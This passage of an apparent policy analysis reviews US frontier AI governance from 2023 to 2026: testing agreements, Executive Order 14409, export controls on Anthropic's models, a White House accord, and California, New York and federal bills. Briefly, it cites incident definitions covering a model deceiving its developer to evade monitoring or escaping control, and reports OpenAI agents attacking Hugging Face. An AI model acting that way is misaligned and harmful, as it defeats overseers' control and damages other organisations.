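NIST already housed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up after the 2023 order. NIST reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. This was closer to the British approach, in which government staff test models themselves. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

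The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier company. They were also voluntary, so they gave NIST no power over developers that chose not to join. The Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks.

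### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government would also help choose those partners. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

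This risk-based definition covers only one kind of risk. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order set no compute threshold, so it has no number to become outdated. Developers can't see the benchmarks, which makes the test hard to game but also means they can't be sure whether a model is covered without asking. The government can run the benchmarks only on a model that exists, whereas the 2023 order required companies to report training they were still planning.

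The new order also did little for the institute that had been testing models. The order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build the system, with NIST consulting. NIST is not among the agencies the order names for the NSA to consult when deciding whether a model is covered. The institute may have been a start at building government expertise, but the government was now building that expertise in other agencies.

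Congressional Research Service analysts warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. They also warned that a federal collection of sensitive model details could attract attackers. The framework was due on August 1, but outsiders had trouble judging it because it still wasn't public. On September 9, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

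The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section therefore creates no power to require licenses, but it doesn't affect any power the government has under other laws. Washington Technology overstated the clause by describing it as an explicit prohibition.

### The export controls on Anthropic

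The difference mattered within ten days, when the administration ordered Anthropic on June 12 to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It had released Fable widely that week. Anthropic said the directive did not specify the national security concerns. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

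The controls lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos, and on June 30 Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the rest. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it no longer needed a license to export the models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

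For those weeks, Anthropic faced something close to the licensing that Toner and Fist wanted to postpone, without the agreed tests they thought licensing would need. The episode also shows that a government can stop a model without a frontier AI law, but this government had no public standard for deciding when to do so.

It probably also made the voluntary review less voluntary, because a developer that has seen a competitor's models go offline has a strong reason to agree when the government asks it to delay or limit a release. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but objected to "the government picking the customers."

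### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

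The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the president's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists them. Each company has until December 31 to engage an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. By the same date, it is to announce how it will introduce technical controls, including some to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

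Toner had asked Congress for outside auditors in 2024, among other things, but she wanted a federal authority to license them, as the FRONTIER Act would provide for its independent verification organizations. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors themselves, which invites the weak scrutiny that Guha and colleagues warned about. The accord sets a deadline for hiring the auditors but, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, none for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to send the auditor's findings to the government.

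## Legislation: California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, 2024 to 2026

The White House accord is voluntary. State lawmakers began work on binding rules more than two years before the accord, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, a model would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet both tests. The bill would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds.

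Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm," such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure costing at least $500 million. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, protected whistleblowers, and made operators of large computing clusters check their customers. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations.

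SB 1047 did not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model, so it was not a licensing law. But it would have made them answer in court for a judgment about risk, and in Toner and Fist's view there were not yet agreed tests for making that judgment. Opponents of the bill included OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would punish original developers for other people's misuse and discourage them from releasing open models.

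Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security." He also criticized it for not taking into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Toner and Fist had also raised the problem of narrow models. But a year later Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold, so the threshold alone can't explain the veto. The two bills differ much more in their requirements.

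### The California report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead a study of frontier AI policy. Cuéllar had coauthored the Carnegie proposal for a national registry from which Toner and Fist took their idea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, names Toner as a reviewer of its draft, though the credit does not show whether her comments changed the text.

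The report took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that companies publish more about their safety and security practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents, and that outside researchers who test models in good faith have legal protection. It argued for disclosure partly from historical examples, including tobacco companies that hid what they knew about the dangers of their products.

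SB 53, also by Wiener, largely follows this advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the time of release and tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours.

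Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from models they use internally. They must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law bars retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers. Only the state attorney general can enforce the rules on frameworks and reports, and only against these large developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

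SB 53 sets no level of safety that a model must reach. The state enforces promises that each company writes for itself, so a vague promise is hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case.

After amendments, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely resembles SB 53. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its requirements apply from January 1, 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models, in May 2026, according to the Washington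 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The main federal proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23 they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a much shorter bill that covers only frontier models (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

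Like SB 53, the bill defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations and includes later training. Splitting one run into two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations, as in the earlier hypothetical case, would very probably not avoid the threshold, because the second stage modifies the first model. The duties then increase in three tiers, and each tier adds to the ones below:

- Any company that has trained or begun training a frontier model must publish a report when it deploys one, and report critical safety incidents.
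- A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does so, and report every three months on risks from internal use.
- A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside assessor licensed by the government.

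This is close to the hybrid of model and company triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. But under the revenue tests, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models. The bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary." Read literally, that could miss a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is presumably a drafting error, but it would again let developers stay under the thresholds by dividing spending among subsidiaries.

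The regulator can raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but cannot lower them. This conflicts with the bill's requirement that the regulator account for better algorithms and set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it. The bill's stated purpose is based on risk, but a threshold that can only rise is better suited to a definition that follows the frontier as it moves.

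### Registration, incidents and fines

Starting one year after enactment, large developers would need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The government would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The statement would contain only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not the compute, planned training runs or test results that Toner and Fist wanted in their registry. The government would get risk information through the other reports, but the bill, unlike President Biden's 2023 order, doesn't require advance notice of a training run.

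An unregistered company would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of the annual AI spending of a company just inside the large tier. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which is probably the more serious threat.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. These incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Members of the public could also file confidential reports.

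Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored its own framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, while SB 53 has no daily multiplier. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue under the federal law.

### Licensed assessors

The bill would license assessors, and developers wouldn't need permission to train or release models. An IVO would examine whether a very large developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO system resembles Toner's 2024 request to the Senate for a federal authority to license auditors, though the bill doesn't name her as a source.

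The assessor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The bill doesn't require the developer to adopt the recommended fixes, although later regulations could.

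Developers would still choose their own IVO, which raises Guha and colleagues' worry about auditors who depend on the companies they check. The bill addresses this mostly through the threat that an IVO could lose its license. The government would have to revoke the license if models that the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended adequate fixes and been ignored. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

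The system also depends on an industry that barely exists. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the government licensed the first one with capacity for a client, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing that first license.

### Emergency orders and the new office

Toner and Fist's registry office had no power to stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

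A provisional order could last 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without warning if the danger left no time for one. The company could get a hearing within the department, but courts could review the order during that period only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was willful, up to ten years in prison.

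These would be the only federal powers for restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, had praised the June draft as a serious attempt to address the dangers lawfully and transparently, pointing to the export controls on Anthropic's Fable. The July bill might not have prevented those controls, because a government that gave a different national security reason, or none, could argue that the restriction on its powers did not apply.

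A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the IVOs. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, up from $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than normal federal salaries, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. H.R. 9925 authorizes no funding for the new office beyond fees to cover the cost of registration. Unless Congress provides money separately, the office would start with many duties and the lack of staff that led Toner and Fist to advise a slow start.

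| | 2023 post | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models at the moving frontier, identified by compute and other criteria | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Models above 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending |
| Duties | Register current and planned models; report tests and security | Publish frameworks and model reports; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Similar publication and reporting, plus company registration, audits and IVOs |
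| Enforcement | Ban on using or trading unregistered models; no stated fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |
| Responsible body | New agency or existing department | Office of Emergency Services; state attorney general | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general |

### The dispute over preemption

The fiercest objections concern preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. That could have displaced several state laws, including three on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

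The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce general laws, and regulate the companies and people who use AI. That addresses much of Haworth's complaint about other kinds of law, but states still could not go beyond the federal rules in those three areas. The July clause also has no expiry date.

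The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The bill's wording is less clear. It blocks laws that impose "new substantive obligations," and California could argue that duties already in force are not new. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

The bill also does not delay preemption, so states would apparently lose their powers at enactment. Large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. In the meantime, neither the states nor the federal government could enforce some of the duties that SB 53 already imposes.

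The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, perhaps after a free-speech challenge by the technology industry, nothing in the bill would end the preemption as well. Adding one sentence to the bill could fix this.

The sponsors reply that developers need one national standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, they warn of a patchwork of state rules. So far California and New York require much the same things, but other states could pass different rules. The sponsors can also point out that state attorneys general would enforce the federal law.

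Safety groups disagreed about the July bill. In an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest safety proposal yet and praised its narrower preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft had included whistleblower protections. Under the July bill, employees could report an incident through the public channel, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them.

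Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, responded to the objection that new regulation burdens innovation by saying that the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares startups. His response is persuasive about paperwork, given the billion-dollar spending test, but less persuasive about emergency orders, which could apply to any developer above 10^26 operations.

### Where the bills stand

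Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another cosponsor, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In early September the bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On September 16, Trahan, Obernolte and eight colleagues sent House leaders a letter calling for urgent action (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

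On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Its clearest difference from H.R. 9925 is that it would let states adopt stronger protections. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

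Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
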